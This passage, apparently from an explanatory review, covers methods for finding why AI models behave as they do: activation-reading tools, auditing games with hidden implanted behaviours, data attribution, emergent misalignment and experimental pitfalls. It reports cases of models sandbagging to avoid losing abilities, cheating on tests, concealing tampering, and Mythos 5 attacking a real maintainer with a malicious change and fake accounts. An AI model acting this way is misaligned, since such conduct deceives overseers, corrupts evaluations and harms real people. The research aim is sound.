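No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same overall result when they studied a second model, when they used more tool calls, and when they had Claude Fable 5 improve the prompts and settings overnight.

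The tools sometimes provided useful information. In one case, the natural-language autoencoder showed that Gemma associated a piece of code with a memorised but wrong explanation, and this corrected the prediction. In another case, the autoencoder misled the predictor. Gemma chose a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned, copying the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of one.

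The descriptions usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked the two. Of 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output included a causal link for only 3 (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but gave the predictor almost no information beyond what was already in the conversation.

Reading activations from a single run gives an analyst a more detailed log of what happened in that run. The log may show that Gemma represented the names "max" and "min" and a range from 2 to 9, but not what Gemma would have written if the names had been different. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding this out may require studying the network's weights or circuits, though they allow that the activations may contain the answer and that better tools could find it.

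The tools let predictors read but not intervene, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment, and one that could steer the model or patch its activations would be approximating it. The result is therefore not evidence against methods that intervene inside a network. The highest possible score is also unclear, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

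A clean edit to the prompt could also reveal the causes of the behaviours in this test, so analysts would not need an activation-reading tool to explain them. Such tools are most needed when no clean edit exists, for example to find out whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced its behaviour. The tools' failure on easier questions is a reason to doubt them on harder ones, but does not prove they fail there.

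### Why the same tools find implanted behaviour

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, where researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and investigators try to discover it. In one 2025 game, three of four human teams found the hidden objective.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for such games. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user, and was trained not to confess it. An automated investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of attempts.

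Activation-reading tools made a large difference in some cases. Some models had learned scepticism towards AI regulation from documents describing that behaviour, and had relatively weak training against confessing. The investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with these models, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But averaged over all behaviours in models trained this way, tools that read or altered activations raised the success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the training against confessing was stronger, the tools lowered the success rate by about 4 points. The best method overall had another model write many varied openings for the model under study to continue. It succeeded in 58.0% of attempts without using activations.

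The way researchers implant a behaviour can also make it unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after training on a narrow topic. The differences point to the topic even on the first few words of unrelated text. After training on false facts about baking, for instance, they correspond to words such as "culinary". An investigator with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of the training. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, so the paper warns that tools which work on such models may not work on others.

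The two kinds of test also involve different tasks. In an auditing game, the investigator has to discover a topic that may appear nowhere in the conversation, and a tool can help by revealing it. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already in the prompt, and the investigator has to distinguish it from everything else there. The tools' success in auditing games is therefore a better argument for using them to find hypotheses than to test them.

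Natural-language autoencoders may add less than it seems, even for finding hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which one had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In at least 60% of attempts at each case, the models named the same cause within their first three guesses.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

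Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour. Each learned to predict whether a proposed edit to one of its own conversations would change what it did. Qwen3-8B improved substantially, including on planted hints that were not part of its training. When a user had stated an opinion, the untrained model always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. On new claims from CHIVE, the trained model did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

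The model might have learned this by using information about its own workings that outsiders lack, which researchers call privileged access. Or it might have learned general facts about how it behaves, which any model could learn from the same data. To find out, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did, so the researchers found no evidence of privileged access.

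Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does report privileged access, in that models learned to explain their own computations better than other models could explain them, even more capable ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that this work found an advantage on planted hints with the same two models as their own study. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear across a wide range of behaviour.

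Researchers also disagree about what it would mean if a model predicted its own behaviour better than other models could. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues argue that models predict similar models better, and that a model is most similar to itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, adds their finding that models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted that of other models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes another possibility, self-simulation, in which a model works out what it would answer and reports the result. Self-simulation would be enough to predict the answer, but it would not show that the model knows why it would give that answer.

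*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for privileged access. It trains Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, the observer, which shares the weights of the assistant that users talk to. The paper then tests whether the observer can detect behaviour such as lying, cheating on a coding task, or changing an answer to please the user. The scores are AUROCs averaged over five tests.

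| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Another, more capable model reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| The assistant answers the question itself | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The gap between the observer and the two larger models suggests that sharing weights helps. But those models did worse than an outside model with no such training, so they may not show how well a trained outside model could do. The observer's lead also depends on the methods answering immediately, since it only roughly matched the outside model that read the conversation when they could reason first.

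Training the observer also required data on the assistant's actual behaviour. The researchers sampled its responses, sometimes after editing the prompt as CHIVE does, and rewarded the observer for predicting the results. An analyst who wanted a similar observer for a different agent would have to collect such data from that agent.

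## What in its training made it behave this way?

The experiments so far change a finished agent or its situation, but an analyst may also want to know why training produced an agent that behaves this way. The suspected cause is then in the training data or the reward, so the analyst has to change that data or reward, train a new agent and compare it with the original. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few training levels, and the new agent learned to pursue it. The coin's fixed position had therefore helped make the original agent ignore it.

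Logs of the finished agent can't show which part of its training caused a behaviour, because the agent had the same training in every run. A record of the training shows only the order of events. If an agent starts taking shortcuts after step 4,000, the examples just before that step may be responsible, or they may have completed a change that thousands of earlier examples began.

Write Train(D, s) for the agent that results from training on data D with random seed s, and B for its behaviour rate. The effect of a set of examples S is then

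effect of S = average over s of [ B(Train(D, s)) − B(Train(D without S, s)) ]

Averaging over training runs is necessary because two runs on the same data can produce different agents. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) calls such averages important, but not the only standard for explaining the behaviour of one particular trained model. Asking how that model would have behaved without the examples is a counterfactual question about a single training run. Retraining with the same seed may not answer it, because removing examples can change the order of the rest.

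Analysts have three main methods, which differ greatly in cost. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from some point in training.

| Method | Main cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Train again without the suspected data | A new training run for each suspect and seed | Whether the data contributed to the behaviour |
| Compare checkpoints from before and after a stage | Running the saved models | Which stage produced the behaviour |
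| Estimate the influence of single examples | Processing the training data once or a few times | Which examples to suspect |

### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applies all three methods to OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published training data and checkpoints. The behaviour arose during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage that trains a model to favour the answer labelled "accepted" over the one labelled "rejected" in each pair.

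Before this training stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". The researchers found the same pattern across 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, taken from real conversations. The effect was stronger in the 32B version of the model.

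Comparing the model with the checkpoint saved before the DPO stage shows that this stage caused the change. Before-and-after comparisons are often weaker evidence because something else may have changed in the meantime, but a saved model does not change by itself, so the earlier checkpoint is exactly what the developers would have had without the DPO stage. The comparison can't show which of the stage's 378,000 pairs were responsible.

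To find training pairs that might have caused the behaviour, the researchers collected 150 requests that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one answered. They subtracted the activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers and averaged the results to get a direction representing the behaviour. For each training pair, they then subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one, and ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched that direction. The top pairs contained harmful requests, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, in which the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused.

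The researchers then changed the data, reran the DPO stage from the earlier checkpoint, and compared the results with a rerun on the unchanged data.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap "accepted" and "rejected" on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

The researchers also removed pairs at random, to check whether less data could explain the improvement. The 63% fall is the most direct evidence that the suspected pairs contributed to the behaviour. Swapping the labels removes 30,000 examples that teach complying but also adds 30,000 that teach refusing, so the larger fall does not mean that the original pairs caused 78% of the behaviour.

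The 84% figure is even harder to interpret. Twenty language models wrote the answers, and if they contributed equally, removing four of them would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% in the first experiment. Each way of ranking the data also picked out a different set of four models, so the result does not identify any four as clearly responsible.

If a thousand training pairs reinforce the same habit, removing any one may change nothing, even though together they cause the habit. This is why removing examples in bulk matters, just as correcting both errors does in the refund case.

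### Estimating influence without retraining

Goodfire also ranked the pairs with two other methods. Using a language model to judge how toxic the answers were cost $500, and a method based on gradients cost about $320. The activation method cost about $30, not counting the work of finding the direction. The researchers had to retrain the model to compare the rankings. The activation method gave the largest reduction when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two did better in the smallest removal.

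Many gradient methods are versions of the influence function:

influence of d on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here d is a training document, q is the answer the analyst wants to explain, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each of the model's weights, and H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the loss curves. Roughly, the score is high if training on d would make q more likely. The score is an approximation around the finished model, so it may differ from what retraining without d would show.

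Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested such methods on invented facts, such as that a fictional function always returns a certain value. The model could only have learned each fact from the documents stating it, so the researchers knew which documents the methods should find. A method called TRAK found about 90% of them when one document stated each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 did. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing. Simple word matching did well throughout, though the invented names probably made matching easier than usual.

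One reason for the failures is that the usual loss gives little weight to words the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives a word probability p, the word's gradient contains a factor of 1 − p. At p = 0.99, this factor shrinks the gradient to a hundredth, even if the word states the fact the analyst is tracing. Averaging over a document dilutes the signal further. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only each document's highest-scoring words. This raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

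Different attribution methods can also point to different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Methods agreed moderately in how they ranked the training data if they used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, but agreed little if they used different kinds. A high score is therefore a reason to test an example by retraining, but it doesn't prove that the example mattered.

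### Emergent misalignment and its baselines

Retraining can also mislead an analyst who compares the new model with the wrong baseline. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, in answer to questions unrelated to code. This is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples leads to broad misbehaviour.

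Gupta and colleagues got misaligned answers from Llama-3.1-8B without insecure code, by training it on harmless but unusual data. One dataset contained unpopular tastes in subjects such as art and music, and the other contained correct answers that mentioned excrement. They asked the model eight open questions from the original study, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% (54 of 918) were misaligned after the first dataset and 4.52% (47 of 1,039) after the second, though the rates depend on which model judges the answers. Another team had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. Without a comparison condition, researchers who found a 4% rate after such training couldn't tell whether the bad code was responsible.

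Both of these datasets were odd, so the results don't show how many misaligned answers ordinary data would have produced. Owain Evans, one of the original study's authors, has put that figure at 1% to 2% for these questions. To separate the possible causes, an analyst needs several comparisons:

| Comparison model | What the comparison helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The model before the extra training | It already gave such answers |
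| One trained on the same questions with ordinary answers | Any extra training would have this effect |
| One trained on equally surprising but harmless answers | Any unusual data would have this effect |
| One trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching | Insecure code has this effect whatever the context |

Defenders of the original finding rely on such comparisons. One of its authors replied to *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) that training on secure code, or on insecure code meant for teaching, had not made models misaligned. The second result suggests that the context in which a model learns to write insecure code matters as well as the code.

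Schreiber and Goldstein define the effect of training on insecure code as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed it, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but wrote about threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. By this measure, only 2 of 12 open models were consistently affected, both with over 200 billion parameters. Three more showed a significant effect with one random seed but not with another.

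In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets, most of them known to cause misbehaviour through bad advice or other bad answers. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same questions with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. The models trained on bad answers scored from 0.001 (Qwen3.8-27B) to 0.565 (Ministral-3-14B), on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible result.

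Some of that increase may come from lost ability rather than misalignment, since Ministral's scores on tests of general ability fell by 6.7 points. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability but scored only 0.217, so lost ability is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Domingues and colleagues used one seed per model and dataset, which is a weakness given how much the seed affected Schreiber and Goldstein's results.

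These controls account for the effect of extra training in general, but they may not account for how unusual the answers are. Good answers are probably easier for a model to predict than bad ones, so training on them changes it less. For example, Bostock trained GPT-4.1 nano on 200 harmless answers about excrement, and trained a control on ordinary answers to the same questions. The first model gave more harmful answers than the control, but its loss at the start of training was also about twice as high (6 against 3), so it had more to learn.

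*Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) provides a better-matched comparison. It keeps the subject of excrement but rewrites the answers in a mystical style, so that a farmer spreading manure becomes "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". This data was even harder for the model to predict, with a starting loss of about 7, yet the trained model gave notably fewer misaligned answers. The experiment is small, but it is evidence against the idea that any sufficiently odd data will cause misalignment.

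The content of the odd data seems to matter. Woodruff, in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes, and notably less often after training on popular tastes expressed in the same contexts and just as strongly. Models may associate unpopular tastes with the kind of character who also says harmful things. The effect may also spread for a more general reason. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the broad version is more stable and efficient, so training may tend towards it.

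*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow training, but found it brittle. It suggests that part of what researchers measure may come from surface features of the data, and recommends controlling for response length, which none of the comparisons in the table does by itself.

Checkpoints saved during training can show when a behaviour appears, which a comparison of finished models can't. Schreiber and Goldstein saved one every few steps and looked for the last at which the insecure-code model was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, this was step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the coding task. The average across the seven runs with emergent misalignment was also 93%. The models could therefore learn most of the task without becoming much more misaligned, although a difference too small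 to be significant may already have been present. With Qwen3-235B, the last such checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so the timing in a single run is a poor guide to which examples caused the change.

### When retraining costs too much

Analysts can rarely afford to retrain the largest models from scratch to test each suspected cause. If comparing checkpoints has shown at which stage the behaviour appeared, they can rerun that stage alone, as Goodfire did. This works for causes in the later stages, which usually cost far less than the initial training.

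An analyst could also retrain a smaller model and assume that the larger one learned the behaviour for the same reason. That assumption would be reasonable for the habit in OLMo 2, which appeared at both sizes. It would have failed for insecure code in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, where an analyst who looked only at the smaller models might have concluded that the code was harmless.

The tail-patch test is a substitute for full retraining that needs less compute. It trains the finished model a little further on the suspected examples and measures how much this changes the probability of the behaviour. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compared this test on small models with full retraining after removing the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked examples. It concludes that the test is a meaningful substitute, but the comparison covered only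 four test texts. The test also measures the effect of training a finished model further on the examples, which is not the same as the effect of leaving them out of its original training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly points out that the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to show it next.

Outsiders often have neither the training checkpoints nor the data. If they have the model from before and after a narrow training stage, they can compare the activations of the two versions and look for the traces described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. These traces suggest what the data was about, but not which part of it caused a behaviour.

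Outsiders who can train a company's model through its online service can also change the training settings. Schreiber and Goldstein could not get checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they repeated the training on insecure code with the learning rate (the size of each training step) cut to 3% of the original. The resulting model showed 76.5% less misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. Both runs used the same data, so the misalignment depended on how strongly the training changed the model as well as on what the examples contained.

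## How can an experiment mislead?

Retraining can mislead an analyst who picks the wrong baseline, and experiments on a finished agent can mislead too. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists three common faults in edits to an agent's prompt or environment: the edit has side effects, it removes only part of the cause, or another factor masks its effect. An edit can also create a situation so unusual that the agent's response is a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

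### An edit that changes two things at once

In a number-guessing test like the one given to Gemini, Kimi K2 Thinking could cheat by reading the file that held the number. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, tested whether it cheated because the prompt presented the task as a serious assessment. When they rewrote the prompt as a casual guessing game, the cheating rate fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But Kimi's chain of thought suggested that the casual prompt also made it treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged it to cheat. The fall may therefore understate the effect of no longer presenting the task as a serious assessment.

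A placebo edit helps separate the effect of a particular change from the effect of changing anything at all. Here, the analyst could reword the prompt just as heavily but still present the task as a serious assessment. If cheating again fell by 20 points, the assessment framing would not explain the drop. Some behaviour is so unstable that almost any edit alters it. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a story whose main character changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a minor rewording. They filtered out such cases before testing how well predictors could anticipate an edit's effect.

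A placebo would not reveal a side effect specific to the real edit, such as the hint of a puzzle. To detect one, the analyst needs a second edit that serves the same purpose in a different way. Aditya and Gerson tried two edits meant to make Kimi K2.5 regard the company's work as legal, in a variant of the funding-email scenario where the surveillance helped a government relocate people. A general statement that all the work was lawful reduced disclosure from 62% to 33%, but a statement citing specific laws reduced it only to 46%. An analyst who had tried only one of these edits would have had no reason to doubt its figure. The researchers do not know why the two results differed.

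### An edit that leaves part of the cause in place

Gerson and Aditya gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test, along with a document stating that any model scoring above 50% would lose some of its abilities instead of being deployed. Although R1 could answer nearly every question, it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. It might have been protecting itself, or it might have thought the user wanted a low score.

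To test for a misunderstanding, the researchers added a sentence explaining that they wanted to measure R1's maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs (50 of 143). An analyst could easily have interpreted this as self-preservation. In many of these runs, R1 mentioned the added sentence in its chain of thought but then prioritised the document, so the researchers concluded that the edit had not corrected the misunderstanding. However, the passage they quote is also consistent with a model that wanted to be deployed, so the chain of thought does not show which explanation is correct.

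Two edits that were more thorough reduced the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. Both removed a phrase about deciding whether to deploy the model, and both made the document longer. One also labelled the section on consequences as something for models to ignore, which could have led R1 to disregard the threat as well as the supposed instruction. The other moved that section to a list of past changes but stated that the policy still applied. R1 nearly always did its best even then, which is better evidence that it had been confused. But the added length may have made the threat less noticeable in both versions. A more thorough edit is less likely to leave part of the cause in place but more likely to change something else.

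Analysts can check whether an edit changed what they meant it to change. In the original funding-email scenario, Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance of people with the monitoring of vehicles and had Kimi justify its changes to the email. Human rights disappeared from its justifications, but ethical reasons still appeared in 26% of them, down from 84%. The edit probably left some ethical concern in place, so ethics may matter more than the measured fall in disclosure suggests.

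### An edit that has no effect

If an edit changes nothing, the analyst may have chosen the wrong factor or changed the right one too little. This problem arose after an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked real people who had no part in the test that the UK's AI Security Institute was running on its hacking skills. The model submitted a malicious change to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It had described the people it was attacking as simulated.

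Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether better evidence would have stopped the attack. They took a summary of the run up to that point, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue with simulated tools. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed, including those with all 16 additions.

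The model does not seem to have overlooked the additions. When the researchers asked it directly, it increasingly answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. About four additions were enough for it to give this answer more often than not. The information therefore changed the model's answers but not its actions.

The experiment also needed a positive control, a condition in which the behaviour should change if the method works. For this, the researchers added a section that told the model not to attack. The model then attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so the method could detect a fall in the attack rate. The 95% interval for that rate is about 3% to 31%, so it is unclear how often the model would ignore such an instruction.

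### Causes that mask one another

Removing one cause may change little if others can still produce the behaviour. In the funding-email scenario, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered disclosure by 6 points when it was the only edit and by 16 points when it followed other edits. Aditya and Gerson suggest that the country began to matter once the other reasons were gone.

Mentioning Myanmar may have mattered as much in the original scenario as in the stripped-down one. With the company in Sweden and everything else unchanged, Kimi did not disclose in 41% of runs. If mentioning Myanmar never prevents a disclosure, it can make a difference only in those runs, and it led to disclosure in 6 out of 41, or 15%. In the stripped-down scenario, the equivalent figure was 16 out of 97, or 16%. When only some of the reasons were removed, it was just 6%, as disclosure fell from 18% to 13% without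 the mention of Myanmar. The lower figure could be due to chance or a real interaction.

An experiment can mislead if it removes suspected causes only one at a time, so analysts also need to remove them together. Four causes give 16 combinations, and an analyst who tests them all can use every run to estimate the effect of each cause.

### A situation unlike the agent's usual ones

Gerson and Aditya criticise their own number-guessing test because its program code reveals where the answer is, which they say no well-made assessment would do. A model may reasonably treat this as part of the puzzle, so its cheating rate on the test is weak evidence of how often it would cheat in ordinary work.

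The problem is especially awkward in the Mythos 5 study. The model wrongly called its targets simulated during the incident, but the targets in the follow-up experiments really were simulated, so the same reasoning would have been correct there. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often, and assessed it only in a separate set of 100 scenarios. The incident supports their argument that evaluators should still take harmful behaviour seriously when a model mentions a simulation, because some models also do so in real use.

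Other interventions can create situations that would never occur naturally, such as a repaired history alongside still-damaged files, or activations outside their normal range. Analysts can reduce this risk by starting from a recorded run and making changes that the agent could plausibly encounter. They should also run the simulation without any edits. If the agent behaves differently than it did originally, the effects of edits in the simulation may not carry over to the original setting.

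### Tests with different weaknesses

No single remedy removes every fault, so *Model Incrimination* looks for agreement between independent experiments. Suppose three tests each have a 20% chance of wrongly supporting an explanation. All three will be wrong together only 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but they could be wrong together as much as 20% of the time if they share a flaw.

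An experiment can mislead if an edit changes more than the factor being tested. DeepSeek R1 concealed tampering much less often when a note named a developer as the culprit than when it named an earlier copy of R1. But changing the culprit might also have made R1 trust the note less. Aditya and Gerson checked how often R1 expressed doubt about the note and found similar rates, 12.2% with the earlier copy and 16.6% with the developer.

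They then left the note unchanged and resampled R1's reasoning until it contained no sentences about the earlier copy's identity. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Resampling has its own weaknesses, but it can't have changed how trustworthy the note was. The two edits to the arithmetic test were less independent of each other, because both removed the same phrase and lengthened the same document.

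### How many runs are enough?

Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed the type checker in 13% of runs. Suppose an analyst expects a clearer instruction to reduce this to 5%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

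The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.13 and p₂ = 0.05, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1606 / 0.0064, or about 200 runs per condition. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects require many more runs than large ones.

| Fall in the behaviour rate | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|
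| 75% to 25% | 12 |
| 65% to 35% | 40 |
| 13% to 5% | 200 |
| 65% to 59% | 1,000 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |

The fall from 65% to 59% followed the move to Sweden in the full funding-email scenario. A smaller experiment could easily miss an effect of that size, so a non-significant result does not show that the country had no effect.

With 30 runs per condition, an analyst would have less than a 20% chance of detecting the fall from 13% to 5%. A significant result would also exaggerate the effect, because the smallest difference that could count as significant is four workarounds against none, a fall of 13 points instead of the true 8.

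A small experiment can also make workarounds seem rarer than they are. Seeing none in 30 runs rules out only rates above roughly 10%, with 95% confidence. An agent that used workarounds in 9.5% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing none, since (1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Trying many edits raises the risk of a false positive. If 15 edits have no effect, there is a 54% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁵), so the analyst should repeat any promising edit with new runs. Karvonen and colleagues set a 50-point threshold for a real effect, which reduces this risk because chance almost never produces such a large change with 30 responses to each version of a prompt.

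Running one scenario more times only makes the estimate for that scenario more precise. To make a claim about an agent's behaviour in general, an analyst needs many different scenarios.

### The same answers, scored differently

The measured rate also depends on who or what scores the answers. Gupta and colleagues had automated judges score a fixed set of answers from the model they had trained on unpopular tastes. The judges rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and answers with low scores counted as misaligned. The researchers varied the judge, the way of calculating the score, and whether answers exactly on a cut-off counted.

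| Judge and type of score | Misaligned, cut-off scores excluded | Misaligned, cut-off scores included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single score | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | 8.0% | 12.9% |

The cut-off for misalignment was 30, and judges often gave exactly that score. Averaging all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, avoids the problem because the result is rarely exactly 30. The company's service did not provide these probabilities for GPT-5 mini.

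Using the same judge for both conditions helps, but the judge's errors can still hide a real difference. Suppose a judge detects 80% of real workarounds and wrongly flags 5% of other runs. True rates of 13% and 5% would appear as about 15% and 9%. The difference shrinks from 8 points to 6, and the analyst needs about 450 runs per condition to detect it instead of 200.

An edit can create a false effect if it changes how often the scoring method is wrong. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception from a model's activations. The probes wrongly flagged between 87% and 100% of honest responses in which the model was sarcastic or reciting an actor's line. An edit that made an agent more sarcastic could therefore appear to make it more deceptive. To guard against this, people can label a random sample of runs from each condition without knowing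 which condition each run came from.

A faulty test can mislead even when its judges agree with people. DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios, reports 97.1% agreement with human judgement, but Gupta and colleagues found that 27 of the scenarios had at least one version that left out a fact the model needed in order to lie. In one, a tax authority asks for proof of a client's donation, but the prompt doesn't tell the model that the donation never took place.

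The wording of a question can also change the result. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the attack would cause harm, six of seven often attacked despite answering that it would. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear conflict between answers and actions in just three.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence by what each lets a researcher claim. The examples here are about a model that agrees with its users too readily.

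| Level | What a study has to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | How often a defined behaviour occurs under stated conditions | The model endorses users' false beliefs at a measured rate |
| Functional | That the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in realistic use | People who talk to the model become more confident in false beliefs |
| Causal-mechanistic | Why the behaviour occurs, using interventions and tests of other explanations | Removing the user's opinion restores the correct answer, and a placebo edit does not |

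A study can provide evidence about what causes a behaviour without providing evidence about the behaviour's function. The cause may be a training signal, part of the prompt, the surrounding software or something inside the network. A controlled edit to part of a prompt can therefore support the claim that this part affects the behaviour, but not a claim about a hidden goal.

As an example of a cause inside the network, Gupta and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a pattern in several models' activations that seemed to control refusals. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but performed almost as well as before on general tests. The general tests matter because a badly damaged model might also stop refusing.

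Some critics argue that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, since calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation. They would ask for functional evidence to strengthen the case for restricting a model's use, and causal evidence to support safety arguments that must hold in new conditions. People may need to act before they know what causes a behaviour, but they should not describe the cause as settled.

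### Who can run the experiment, and what they need to save

Experiments that require only short responses to edited prompts can be cheap. For example, one of the automated investigations by Karvonen and colleagues costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus as the investigator, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. But if a single run of a long task costs $5, comparing two conditions with 200 runs each costs $2,000.

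Lack of access can be a greater obstacle to an experiment than lack of money. Outsiders could not have run the same experiments as Järviniemi and colleagues, who had the models' full chains of thought and could switch off the filters that normally block hacking. Only a few researchers at the institute and Anthropic could read the unedited logs, though the institute is also sharing them with the evaluator METR for an independent review.

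The incident involved real people and live services, so nobody could safely repeat it. Instead, the researchers had a language model invent the tools' replies based on the original logs. This let them test what Mythos 5 would do next, but not how the real maintainer would have responded.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that treats the randomness of models' decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing an incident. Analysts can still estimate behaviour rates by running the agent many times from the same point, but only if someone saved enough to restore that point:

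- **Everything the model read and wrote.** *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) includes the system prompt, the user's request and the results of tool calls. If the agent summarised its own history, the summaries belong here too.
- **The model and its settings.** These include the exact version of the model, the sampling settings and the version of the surrounding software.
- **The state of the environment.** *If we had a misalignment warning shot* asks for snapshots of the file system as well as the message history. Databases and the agent's stored notes matter for the same reason.
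- **The position of each random-number stream.** Without it, a restored copy can diverge from the original run, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found.
- **Copies of outside material.** A web page may change after the run, so a link is not enough. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also calls for a full record of where such material came from.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* gives six months as the minimum time to keep logs, while *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping them longer when an agent does riskier work, such as handling money. It also proposes publishing edited versions of logs and giving investigators more complete ones, because logs often contain private information. Storing this much data efficiently, in a form that nobody can secretly alter, is still an unsolved problem.
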